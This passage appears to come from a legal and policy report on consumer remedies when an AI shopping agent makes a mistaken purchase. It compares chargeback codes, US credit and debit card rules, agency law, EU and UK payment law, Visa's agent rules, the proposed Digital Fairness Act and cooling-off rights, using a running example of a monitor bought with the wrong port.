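Suppose the monitor buyer tells her bank exactly what happened. The bank might file the dispute under 13.3 or 4853. The merchant replies with a delivery record and the product page, which lists the monitor's ports correctly. She received the product described on the page, so the merchant should win. If she has posted the monitor back and the merchant has refused a refund, the bank might try 13.7 instead. The merchant then produces the checkout page, where "final sale" appeared beside the price. It makes no difference that the agent passed over those words and she never saw them. In either case her bank would reverse the temporary credit, and after a 13.7 claim she might not have the monitor either.

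Suppose she tells the bank that she knows nothing about the charge. The bank files the dispute under 10.4 and credits her account, and $280 leaves the merchant's account. The merchant looks for two earlier purchases with a matching IP address or device, but the order came from a data centre. It can still send proof of delivery to her home, or records of the agent logging in with her account, which may persuade the issuer. If they don't, she keeps the credit. She also doesn't have to return the monitor to claim fraud, since she has said that she never ordered it.

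So the monitor buyer will probably lose if she gives the honest account, but has a reasonable chance of winning with the false one. She may even believe the false account. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* describes a hypothetical customer who disputes an unsatisfactory purchase on the ground that she never authorised it first-hand. The monitor buyer could likewise say sincerely that she did not choose this monitor. But code 10.4 is for people who took no part in the transaction, and she gave an agent her card and told it to buy a monitor. The industry would call her claim first-party misuse, meaning a false or unfounded dispute by the real customer.

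This can also make chargeback records less useful as evidence about agents. If users with a legitimate complaint file under the fraud code, the agent's error will be recorded as fraud, and nobody reading the records will learn that the agent confused two ports.

### Whether the networks have added a category for agents

By early December 2026, neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have published a reason code or dispute procedure for agents' mistakes. Visa's public rules have mentioned agent transactions since April, but the provisions FBT Gibbons describes cover identity checks and payment tokens. The firm found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. After Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July, TinyFish reported that neither network's current guides contained an agent-specific code or a place in the dispute file for the user's instructions.

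The autumn rule changes don't seem to add a dispute condition for agents' mistakes. Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a card processor's list of changes planned for October, includes the retirement of one old Visa dispute condition but no new one for agents. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, which covers the main updates for merchants, doesn't mention one either. None of the six new or improved dispute tools Visa announced in April deals with a purchase that an agent got wrong.

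A private procedure may exist that these public documents don't show. Visa omits proprietary material and some security details from its published rules, and banks receive notices that the public does not.

Visa's one change for agents, a new login option in Compelling Evidence 3.0, helps merchants defeat fraud claims about agents' purchases. Visa did not give users a new claim to file instead of a false fraud claim. FBT Gibbons advises banks to decide now how they will classify a dispute in which the customer gave an agent her card but rejects what it bought. Until the card networks settle the question, two banks could classify the same dispute over a monitor differently.

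## Whether the law treats the agent's purchase as the user's own

If the law treats the monitor order as the buyer's own, she owes $280 and has no fraud claim. If it treats the order as somebody else using her card without permission, her bank may have to return most or all of the money.

Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents. Lawyers must therefore apply older rules about people who act for others, and the result depends partly on how the user paid.

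### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law applies when one person (the agent) deals with others on behalf of another (the principal). Agents have actual authority to do what they can reasonably believe the principal wants, given what the principal has told them. Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal leaves unstated. For example, someone who agrees to buy a monitor for a friend may also give the shop the friend's address and accept ordinary delivery terms.

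Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a purchase binds the principal if she makes it look as if the agent can act for her and the seller reasonably believes it. This holds even if she had privately told the agent not to make the purchase.

The monitor buyer's agent probably had no actual authority to buy this monitor, because she had asked for one that works with her laptop. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, describes a harder case, in which an agent books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every requirement the user set, but she has one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she had implicitly asked for a ticket she could use.

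The shop knew none of this. It saw a valid card, a name and an address, and had no reason to think about laptops. Even if it realised that an AI agent was ordering, it could reasonably assume that the cardholder had sent the agent to buy a monitor. Apparent authority would then bind her to the purchase. That argument might fail if the shop had reason to doubt the agent's authority, for example if the payment token carried a visible $300 limit and the shop charged $340.

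Software may not qualify as an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, the order is the user's own, as if she had ordered the wrong monitor herself. A court could also treat the agent provider as her agent, since a company can be one, and ask what authority the company had. She would probably lose against the shop on either view. The choice matters more if she sues the provider, because a legal agent owes its principal duties of care and obedience.

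### Paying by credit card in the US

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of her credit card. She owes at most $50, or less if the unauthorised user had spent less by the time she notified the issuer. She would get back at least $230 for the monitor. But the use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it.

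Both conditions are a problem for her. She handed the agent her card details, which is good evidence of apparent authority. She also has a working $280 monitor, which a bank could call a benefit even though she can't connect it to her laptop.

An Alabama appeals court considered a similar overspend in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorised use, because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily. It worried that a dishonest cardholder could otherwise let friends run up large bills and then pay only $50. An agent that spends $340 against a $300 limit seems to be in much the same position as Martin's associate.

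In its official commentary on Regulation Z, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) leaves it to state law to determine who has authority, so courts in two states could reach different answers about the same AI agent. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in November 2026. It cites a white paper in which the Consumer Bankers Association calls the apparent authority test unclear for these agents.

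Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge as a billing error if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. This right does not depend on whether the agent had authority to make the purchase. She has to notify the issuer in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. She does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

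"As agreed" refers to the agreement with the shop, and the shop sent the monitor shown on its product page. "Not accepted" gives her a slightly stronger argument. If she refuses the parcel or rejects the monitor as soon as she opens it, she can say that she never accepted it. But US sales law gives her a right to reject goods only if they don't match the contract, and this monitor matches it. Her rejection might still prevent acceptance, but it would be wrongful, and the shop could claim damages from her. Once she has accepted the goods, she can't use the billing-error right to complain about their quality.

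Goodwin thinks the provision makes it easier for consumers to back out of an agent's purchase, and expects some who just dislike the agent's choice to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. When such a claim succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice.

### Paying by debit card in the US

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer looks more generous to consumers at first, because it doesn't mention apparent authority. The text on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines such a transfer as one made by someone "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. An agent that went beyond its instructions had no actual authority, so its purchase would seem to qualify as unauthorised.

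But an exclusion in the same definition removes most of this protection. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told her bank that the person could no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable for transfers made by, for example, a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave. Telling the bank after the monitor arrives protects her only against the agent's later purchases.

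Chargeflow treats whether an AI agent is a "person" for this purpose as an open question, and reports that the law firm Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association have both raised it. Goodwin considers the legal position between users and their banks largely settled, and says that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the result.

Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the agent's provider is an organisation. If a court decided that no person other than the consumer was involved, the transfer would presumably count as the consumer's own, so it would not be unauthorised either.

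Regulation E's error-correction procedure gives the consumer 60 days from the statement to report an error. The bank must normally investigate within 10 business days, or within 90 days for a debit card purchase if it provisionally credits the consumer's account. The errors covered include unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and the bank's own arithmetic mistakes, but not disputes over goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

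| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the payment was unauthorised | Fails if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Fails if the user gave the agent her means of access and had not told the bank to stop it |
| Most she can lose if the claim succeeds | $50 | $50 if she reports within two business days, then $500, with no cap on later transfers if she misses the 60-day window |
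| Claim over goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Available | Not available |

The monitor buyer may see from the label on the box that the port is missing and refuse the parcel at the door. If she paid by credit card, she can report a billing error, and the issuer must investigate while she withholds the $280, though she may still lose. If she paid by debit card, the money has already left her account, and the bank can reject the claim without considering whether she accepted the goods. She can still ask for a chargeback, but she would be relying on the card networks' dispute rules, which also cover debit cards, rather than on a federal right.

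The 10-day and 90-day limits apply to the bank, so they don't help a user who notices the charge after her own 60 days have run out.

### Bank transfers by businesses

Regulation E protects only consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a digital key. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

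Suppose a small firm's agent buys 100 unsuitable monitors and sends the supplier $28,000 by bank transfer. The bank checks the firm's digital key and pays. The firm could avoid liability by proving that the payment order came from someone it had not entrusted with its payments and who had not gained access through the firm. It can't prove that because it gave the agent the key.

Article 4A also has a rule for payments that go to the wrong recipient, exceed the intended amount or go out twice. The sender can escape liability if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure to detect such errors, and can show that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error by doing the same. A firm could use this rule if its agent sent a duplicate payment. The rule would not help with the 100 monitors, because the supplier received exactly the invoiced amount.

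### When software makes the contract

Even if the bank owes the user nothing, she might try to cancel the sale itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. That definition includes both a simple shop checkout and an AI agent.

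Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The monitor buyer therefore can't escape the sale just by showing that she never saw the product page.

Section 10 seems more promising because it covers mistakes. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout, and the checkout gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order. To cancel, she must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

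However, this rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. Here the monitor buyer's own agent, not the buyer herself, dealt with the shop's checkout and made the mistake. Most checkouts also show the order for review before payment, which would normally defeat the claim, and it might not matter that only software looked at the review page.

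She could reply that the agent belongs to the provider, so she was dealing with someone else's machine when she typed her request. This argument has some force if she made an error, such as typing $3,000 instead of $300. But at best it would undo her dealings with the provider, not the purchase, because the shop took no part in that conversation and its own software worked correctly.

For other errors, section 10 refers to the ordinary law of mistake. A US buyer can sometimes cancel a contract because of her own serious mistake, but usually only if the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop asked to deliver 40 monitors to a one-bedroom flat may have reason to suspect an error, but it would have no reason to suspect one in an order for a single monitor.

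Shops and agent providers could build on another rule in Section 10. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel the effect of an error the other would have detected by following it too. For instance, a checkout protocol could require the shop to compare each total with the user's limit. If the shop skipped the comparison, the user might be able to cancel an order that exceeded the limit.

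### Consent in Europe and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. This test replaces actual or apparent authority with consent, and regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 applies the same one. Somebody else can start a payment on the payer's behalf, so an agent can do this without being the payer.

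A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The payer may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in the UK) of the loss if somebody used her lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that the card was used is not necessarily enough.

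The user must report the problem without undue delay once she knows of it, and no later than 13 months after the payment. The 13-month limit gives inattentive users much more time than the American limit of 60 days. In the subscription model discussed earlier, 92% of buyers look at their charges at least once within 13 months.

A user consents to a payment, not to a particular set of goods. If she let her agent spend up to €300 on a monitor, she consented to a payment of €280, even if the monitor lacks the ports she wanted. It is less clear that she consented to a payment of €340. If her bank had agreed to enforce the €300 limit, she has a good argument that she never consented to more. If she mentioned the limit only in a chat with her agent, the bank will probably reply that the payment was made with valid credentials and in the agreed form.

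PSD2 also provides a refund for some payments that the payer did authorise. Article 76 applies to payments initiated by or through the payee (here, the shop), which can include card payments. The payer can claim if

- her authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and
- the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

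Under Article 77 she has eight weeks from the date of the debit to ask for the money back. The bank then has 10 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal.

For example, a household might tell a grocery agent to keep its cupboards stocked. The agent normally spends about €80 a week, but one week it spends €240. The larger sum probably meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on what counts as the authorisation. The household's standing instruction contained no amount, but the checkout showed the exact total before the agent paid. If the agent's click at the checkout counts as the household's consent, Article 76 doesn't apply.

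The hotel booking from an earlier section, where the page left out tax, fits Article 76 more easily, because neither the user nor her agent knew the final amount when the agent booked. The monitor purchase doesn't fit at all, because the price was exact and within her limit, and Article 76 doesn't cover the quality or suitability of what she bought. It also doesn't cover an agent's payments by ordinary bank transfer, because the payer's side starts those payments directly.

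### Section 75 and intermediaries

UK credit card users have a further right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. If a supplier breaks its contract or misrepresents what it sells, the card issuer is liable alongside it, provided the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim her losses directly from the issuer, without a chargeback or its short deadlines.

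The right depends on a link between the cardholder, the issuer that lends her the money, and the supplier she pays with it. An intermediary can break this link. If she pays a marketplace or a payment service, which then pays the shop separately, the issuer may argue that it financed a payment to the intermediary, not a purchase from the shop. A merchant's use of an acquirer doesn't break the link, as the Court of Appeal held in *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB* (2006).

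Most purchasing agents probably don't break the link. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) reports that under both OpenAI's and Google's commerce protocols, the seller remains the merchant of record, meaning the business that takes the card payment. The agent passes on payment details but doesn't buy and resell the goods. The link is more likely to break if the agent provider charges the user's card and then pays the shop with its own money.

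An intact link helps only if the shop did something wrong, and the monitor's seller did not. The buyer might instead rely on her contract with the agent provider, since UK law requires businesses to perform services for consumers with reasonable care and skill. If she paid more than £100 for the agent service by credit card, and the provider failed to take reasonable care, section 75 could in principle make her card issuer liable for that failure too. Her loss might then include the money she wasted on the monitor. This argument is untested, and a £20-a-month subscription would probably fall below the price threshold.

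### Visa's clause on the agent provider's actions

Visa's rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action of an Agentic Payment Provider, Visa's term for a registered company whose agents make payments. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April. Chargeflow locates the requirements in section 4.1.23 of the rulebook's 24 October 2026 edition, which earlier editions numbered 4.1.24.

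Other parts of the section give these companies duties:

- They must verify the user's identity and get her consent before they store her card or act on her instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date.
- The agent may buy only within criteria that the user has set.
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after processing, the same length of time as Visa's filing limit for online fraud disputes.
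- Repeat purchases need the user's consent and continue until she changes or cancels them, or they expire.

These duties are hard to reconcile with the clause on responsibility. If an agent ignores the cardholder's $300 limit, the provider has broken the rule on criteria, and Visa can disqualify it from the programme. But the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase, because the clause covers "any actions". Neither rule gives her a way to get her money back.

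The clause will probably matter most in fraud disputes. A merchant can now argue that an order from a registered provider counts as involving an authorised person, even if the cardholder never saw it. Chargeflow notes that Visa doesn't explain how an issuer should weigh the clause in a particular case. The clause also doesn't stop a cardholder from claiming that the goods differ from their description.

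Visa's rules alone also can't determine what a user owes her bank, because Visa describes them as governing the participation of its client financial institutions, and an ordinary cardholder isn't one. Her bank could put a similar clause in her card agreement, but it still couldn't charge her more than $50 for a credit card purchase that counts as unauthorised under Regulation Z, or refuse a refund that UK or EU payment law requires. The clause therefore has most effect where the law is unclear, as it often is for AI agents.

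### Proposals to change the law

The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, asked the CFPB in March 2026 to update Regulation E. According to Chargeflow, the think tank wanted consumers who use an approved agent to keep their right to have errors corrected. The change would address the exclusion for payments made by someone the consumer has given access to her account. A debit card user whose agent spent $340 against a $300 limit could then have her bank examine a claim that the agent had exceeded its authority.

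Changing that exclusion would not give her a claim over the wrong port unless the CFPB also added something like Regulation Z's right to dispute goods. Banks would have good reason to object, since they would have to investigate mistakes they didn't make and couldn't have detected. There is little sign of new federal rules. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, although he also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

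The UK government seems more willing to change its rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) reported in July that the government wanted to deal with the legal questions as a priority. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the Payment Services Regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents, and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

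The Treasury doesn't propose an answer. It has already decided to revoke the detailed rules on strong customer authentication, the extra identity check for many electronic payments, so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible ones. That could make it easier for agents to pay without a person present. Users would then depend more on the liability rules, which the Treasury has left open. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the government had published no response by 16 November.

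The most specific proposal is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a draft regulation of 11 November. Article 26 covers automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the definition of these systems doesn't depend on the EU's legal definition of AI. It may therefore include simple tools that follow fixed rules, and it applies even if the user approves every purchase.

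On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether the agent must ask her before every contract, only before contracts that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or never. She could change her choice at any time. Before asking, the agent would have to show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. This would prevent some expensive surprises, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a missing port.

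Article 26 gives more protection against steered choices. If the agent provider may receive payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, it must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told the agent never to ask. Dolejš cites Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, who sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". The duty wouldn't cover an agent that favours the top row of a page for no commercial reason.

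The proposal would apply to traders that target EU consumers, wherever they are based, according to Freshfields' *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act*. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the rules would start to apply 12 months after entry into force, which it considers short for the amount of redesign involved. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the text may change considerably.

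Chargeflow notes that Article 26 leaves the validity of the contract to national law, so even if it passes unchanged, it will not settle whether the agent's mistaken purchase binds the user. But the user would keep her ordinary consumer rights even if she had let the agent buy without asking her. In the EU these include a right to cancel many online purchases without giving a reason, so the buyer of the monitor might not have to prove a mistake.

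## Cooling-off rights and return windows

Chargebacks and claims of unauthorised payment depend on somebody having done something wrong, so they work poorly for an agent's mistakes. A right to cancel without giving a reason lets the monitor buyer get her money back if she acts in time and returns the monitor. She doesn't have to show that the shop misled her or that her agent exceeded its authority.

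Buyers in the EU and the UK have a legal cooling-off right for most online purchases, while buyers in the US mostly depend on the shop's own return policy.

### The EU right of withdrawal, step by step

The cooling-off right comes from the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive. It protects people who buy from a business for private purposes. A firm whose agent bought 100 unsuitable monitors couldn't use this right, and neither could someone whose agent bought a used monitor from a private seller.

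The buyer has 14 days to cancel. For goods, the period starts when she or someone she has named, such as a neighbour, receives them. The delivery day doesn't count, so if a monitor arrives on 1 December, she has until the end of 15 December. If one order comes in several parcels, the period starts when the last one arrives. For services and downloads, it starts on the day of the contract.

For regular deliveries under a single contract, the 14 days run from the first delivery. If an agent signs a household up for monthly cat food this way, later boxes don't start a new period. If the agent places a separate order each month, each box has its own 14 days. The household may not know which arrangement the agent chose.

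To withdraw, the buyer must tell the shop, using a standard form or any other clear statement. Posting the parcel back without such a statement is not enough. The notice counts if she sends it before the deadline, even if the shop reads it later. If the shop denies receiving it, she has to prove that she sent it.

Proof is now easier to get. Mondaq reports that since 19 June 2026 all online traders active in the EU have had to provide a "withdrawal button", although Belgium missed the deadline for putting the rule into national law. The new Article 11a, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, sets out the steps:

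1. The shop displays a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period.
2. The buyer gives or confirms her name, the contract she wants to cancel and an electronic address for the reply.
3. She presses a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal".
4. The shop sends an acknowledgement that includes the date and time of her notice.

An agent that completed the checkout could presumably complete these steps for her too. Where the button belongs is less clear when the agent ordered through a commerce protocol and nobody visited the shop's website. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains that buyers must be able to withdraw directly where they concluded the contract, which might mean inside the agent's chat window. If the button is missing, buyers can still withdraw by form or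 email.

After giving notice, the buyer has 14 days to send the goods back. The shop also has 14 days from the notice to refund her, but it can hold the money until the goods arrive or she proves she has posted them. The refund includes the original delivery charge, up to the price of the shop's cheapest standard delivery. She normally pays the return postage, unless the shop has agreed to pay it or failed to tell her she would have to.

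The consumer may examine the goods as far as needed to find out what they are and whether they work. For example, she can plug in a monitor and check the picture. If she uses it for ten days and scratches the stand, the shop can charge her for the lost value.

Withdrawal also ends contracts attached to the purchase, such as an extended warranty from the same shop. A separate rule covers extras that a shop adds by default. If the agent doesn't untick a pre-ticked box for gift wrapping, the buyer can reclaim that charge even if she keeps the monitor.

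### Up to a year more if the shop didn't inform the buyer

A shop must tell buyers about the right of withdrawal before they order. If it doesn't, the withdrawal period lasts 12 months longer. For the monitor delivered on 1 December 2026, the last day would be 15 December 2027. If the shop tells the buyer about the right on 1 March 2027, she has 14 days from then. She also owes nothing for wear and tear if the shop didn't tell her before she ordered.

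The extension makes a large difference to users who aren't paying attention. In the subscription model discussed earlier, only about 9% of buyers would look at their charges within 14 days, compared with 92% within 12 months and 14 days. The extension matters most for services, because no parcel arrives to remind the user of the purchase.

The UK has nearly the same rules in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, which implemented the directive before the country left the EU. Buyers have 14 days after delivery to cancel and another 14 to return the goods, and they get the same 12-month extension if the shop doesn't tell them about this right. A UK shop can deduct the cost of excessive handling directly from the refund. UK law doesn't require the EU's withdrawal button, but a UK shop that sells to EU consumers may still need one. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides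 for a new 14-day cancellation period when a free trial turns into a paid subscription or a subscription renews for a year or more. This would help users who forget about subscriptions their agents signed them up for.

### If only the agent saw the terms

The shop that sold the monitor may have explained the right of withdrawal on a checkout page that only the agent opened. If that doesn't count as informing the buyer, she could have more than a year to cancel the purchase.

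The shop has a good argument that showing the information to the agent counts as giving it to the consumer. The directive lets a trader make the information available in a way suited to the medium, and it doesn't require anyone to read it. People who scroll past the terms have still had the chance to see them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm William Fry, describes the Commission's recent proposal as based on the premise that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for her. On that premise, a court could treat information shown to the agent as shown to her.

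The shop must also give the consumer the same information in a form she can keep, such as an email, by the time it delivers the goods. The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about similar duties. In *Content Services* (2012), it held that a link to a web page did not amount to giving consumers the information. In *BAWAG* (2017), a case under payments law, it held that a bank had not "provided" information just by leaving it in a customer's online banking mailbox. The bank also had to draw her attention to it, for example by emailing an address she regularly used.

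The result may therefore depend on which email address the agent gave at checkout. If it gave the user's address and the confirmation arrived there, she has the information and gets the ordinary 14 days to withdraw. If it gave an address that only the agent provider's software reads, she can argue that the shop never informed her, and the shop bears the burden of proof. Courts may be reluctant to accept that argument, because the shop had no way to know that nobody read the mailbox.

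The order button raises a similar problem. A shop must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay, normally by pressing a button that makes this clear. If it doesn't, the order doesn't bind her, so she doesn't need the right of withdrawal. An agent's click on a properly labelled button is probably enough, but an order sent through a protocol with no button or equivalent step is more doubtful.

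According to Freshfields, the Commission's review of EU consumer law found it fairly ready for automated contracting because its rules don't depend on a particular technology. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarises the opposing view of law professor Christoph Busch, who thinks lawmakers must adapt consumer law so that it works when machines carry out the transactions. The information duties support Busch's view, since they are meant to help a person decide, and in these cases no person was deciding. Legal 500 reports that Article 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ease these duties when both sides use automated systems.

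### If the agent ticks the box that ends the right

A contract term that waives or restricts the right of withdrawal doesn't bind the consumer, so a shop can't remove the right by writing "final sale" beside the price.

A buyer of digital content, such as a downloaded game, loses the cooling-off right once the download begins, but only if she has expressly agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged that she thereby loses the right, and received the shop's confirmation of both. Shops usually collect the agreement and acknowledgement with a tick box, which an agent trying to complete the purchase will tick.

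It is unsettled whether a buyer has consented to an immediate download, and acknowledged losing her cooling-off right, if her agent ticks the box for her. The directive leaves general contract law to the member states, and people can ordinarily authorise somebody else to agree to things for them. A user who asks her agent to buy a game so that she can play it tonight has more or less requested an immediate download, but she hasn't necessarily acknowledged losing a right she may never have heard of. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act she would keep her consumer rights despite delegating the purchase, but that doesn't clearly settle whether the agent can tick the box.

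Under the directive, a buyer who withdraws owes nothing for digital content supplied without valid consent, so the shop bears the whole loss even if she has finished the €60 game. A cautious shop could ask the buyer to confirm directly, or delay the download for 14 days, which few customers would like. The agent provider could also ask her for permission the first time this comes up, and show the shop a record of her answer.

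With services, a buyer who asked for an immediate start can still withdraw before the service is complete, but must pay for the part she has received. If her agent takes out a €120 annual subscription and she cancels after 10 days, she owes about €3.29 (120 × 10 / 365). She owes nothing if she never expressly asked for the early start.

A streaming subscription could fall under either rule. William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day Part 2* describes a case in which the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether Sky's streaming package counts as digital content. If it does, a subscriber can lose the cooling-off right as soon as streaming begins. If it is a service, she can normally cancel within 14 days and pay only for the days used.

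### What the November 2026 proposal would change

The Commission's proposal for a simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. It came out on the same day as the Digital Fairness Act. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that the proposal would clarify how consumers can cancel digital media subscriptions within the withdrawal period, which may resolve the uncertainty over streaming. The proposal would also simplify the information that traders must give before repeat in-app purchases.

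EUbusiness mentions no change to the 14-day period, return postage or the 12-month extension. The European Commission describes the amendments as targeted and says they reduce the burden on traders while maintaining consumer protection. The proposal therefore looks unlikely to change how easily most purchases by agents can be cancelled. Shorter notices for repeat purchases could make those purchases easier to overlook, though an agent that buys game items every week may not be showing its user the notices anyway.

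### What buyers can't cancel

The directive excludes several kinds of purchase, mostly because the seller couldn't resell what came back:

- **Custom goods.** If an agent orders curtains cut to the wrong width, the buyer has to keep them. The Court of Justice held in *Möbel Kraft* (2020) that this applies even if the seller hasn't started making them.
- **Perishables.** A grocery agent's surplus tins can go back, but its surplus salmon can't.
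- **Dated bookings.** Hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure events for a specific date are excluded, so the hotel guest whose agent overspent has no right to cancel.
- **Passenger transport.** The right doesn't cover flights, trains or buses at all.
- **Opened sealed goods.** The buyer can't return software or recordings once she has broken the seal, or goods such as cosmetics that are then unsuitable for return on hygiene grounds. The Court of Justice interpreted the hygiene exception narrowly in *slewo* (2019), which allowed a buyer to return a mattress after removing its protective film.
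- **Completed services.** The right ends once the seller has fully performed a service, if the buyer agreed to an early start and acknowledged this consequence.

Agents can easily make expensive mistakes when booking hotels and flights. These bookings have many details to get wrong, including the date, the airport and the number of guests, and they often cost more than a product such as a monitor. For these purchases, a check before payment is more useful than the right of withdrawal.

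### The US rules

The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule won't help the user of a purchasing agent, because it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, by post or by phone. The rule was a response to high-pressure salespeople, and it gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The minimum price is $25 for sales at home and $130 elsewhere.

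Air travel is an exception to this lack of protection. Under a Department of Transportation rule adopted in 2011, airlines must let customers either cancel a booking without penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for 24 hours without paying. The airline chooses which to offer, and the rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure. The rule was still in force at the end of 2025.

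The one-day cancellation window suits agents' errors well, because many of them are visible in the confirmation email. The traveller whose agent left her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags could notice the problem the same evening and cancel. But she has to check within a day, and she may need to have booked directly with the airline, since the rule doesn't apply to online travel agencies, which an agent looking for the lowest fare could easily use.

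### Shop return policies

For most other online purchases, US buyers rely on the shop's own return policy. Many large retailers accept returns for 30 days or more, which is longer than EU law requires. But a shop can generally refuse returns on particular items if it says so before the sale.

The National Retail Federation, the US industry's trade body, estimated in October 2025 that customers would return 15.8% of that year's retail sales and 19.3% of online sales. The total returns would be worth about $850 billion, excluding the cost of handling them. A shop with an ordinary return policy therefore already handles far more returns than purchasing agents could cause at their present scale.

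Returns can be expensive for the shop to handle. It has already paid for delivery, and it must inspect the item, repackage it and often sell it at a discount. Optoro, which sells returns software and so has an interest in the problem, estimated in 2021 that a retailer spent about $33 on the return of a $50 item.

Retailers have responded by making returns less attractive. Zara began charging UK customers for posted returns in 2022, and H&M followed in 2023. In 2024, ASOS began deducting a fee from the refunds of some customers who return a lot of items, and Amazon cut its return period for many electronics in Europe from 30 days to 14, the legal minimum. A user who returns many of her agent's mistaken purchases could look like one of the customers these policies target.

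Return fees also determine which errors are worth correcting. If sending an item back costs $8, a user won't return it to recover the $5 that the agent overpaid. Small overcharges will therefore go uncorrected even if the user notices them and has the right to return the goods.

### The monitor in the EU and in the US

Suppose the monitor buyer lives in Germany and paid €280 plus €14 for express delivery, which her agent chose over standard delivery at €6. The monitor arrives on 1 December. She finds the port is missing, and on 3 December she presses the shop's withdrawal button. The words "final sale" don't affect her right to withdraw. She posts the monitor back for €15, and the shop refunds €286, the price plus standard delivery. The mistake has cost her €23, made up of the extra €8 for express delivery and €15 for return postage.

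She never had to explain whose mistake it was. If the shop refuses to refund her, she can go back to her bank with proof that she cancelled and returned the goods, which gives her a much better case than she had in the chargeback example.

In the US, the same buyer has no legal right to change her mind, and the shop's policy rules out a return. Unless the shop makes an exception when she asks or she resells the monitor, she loses $280.

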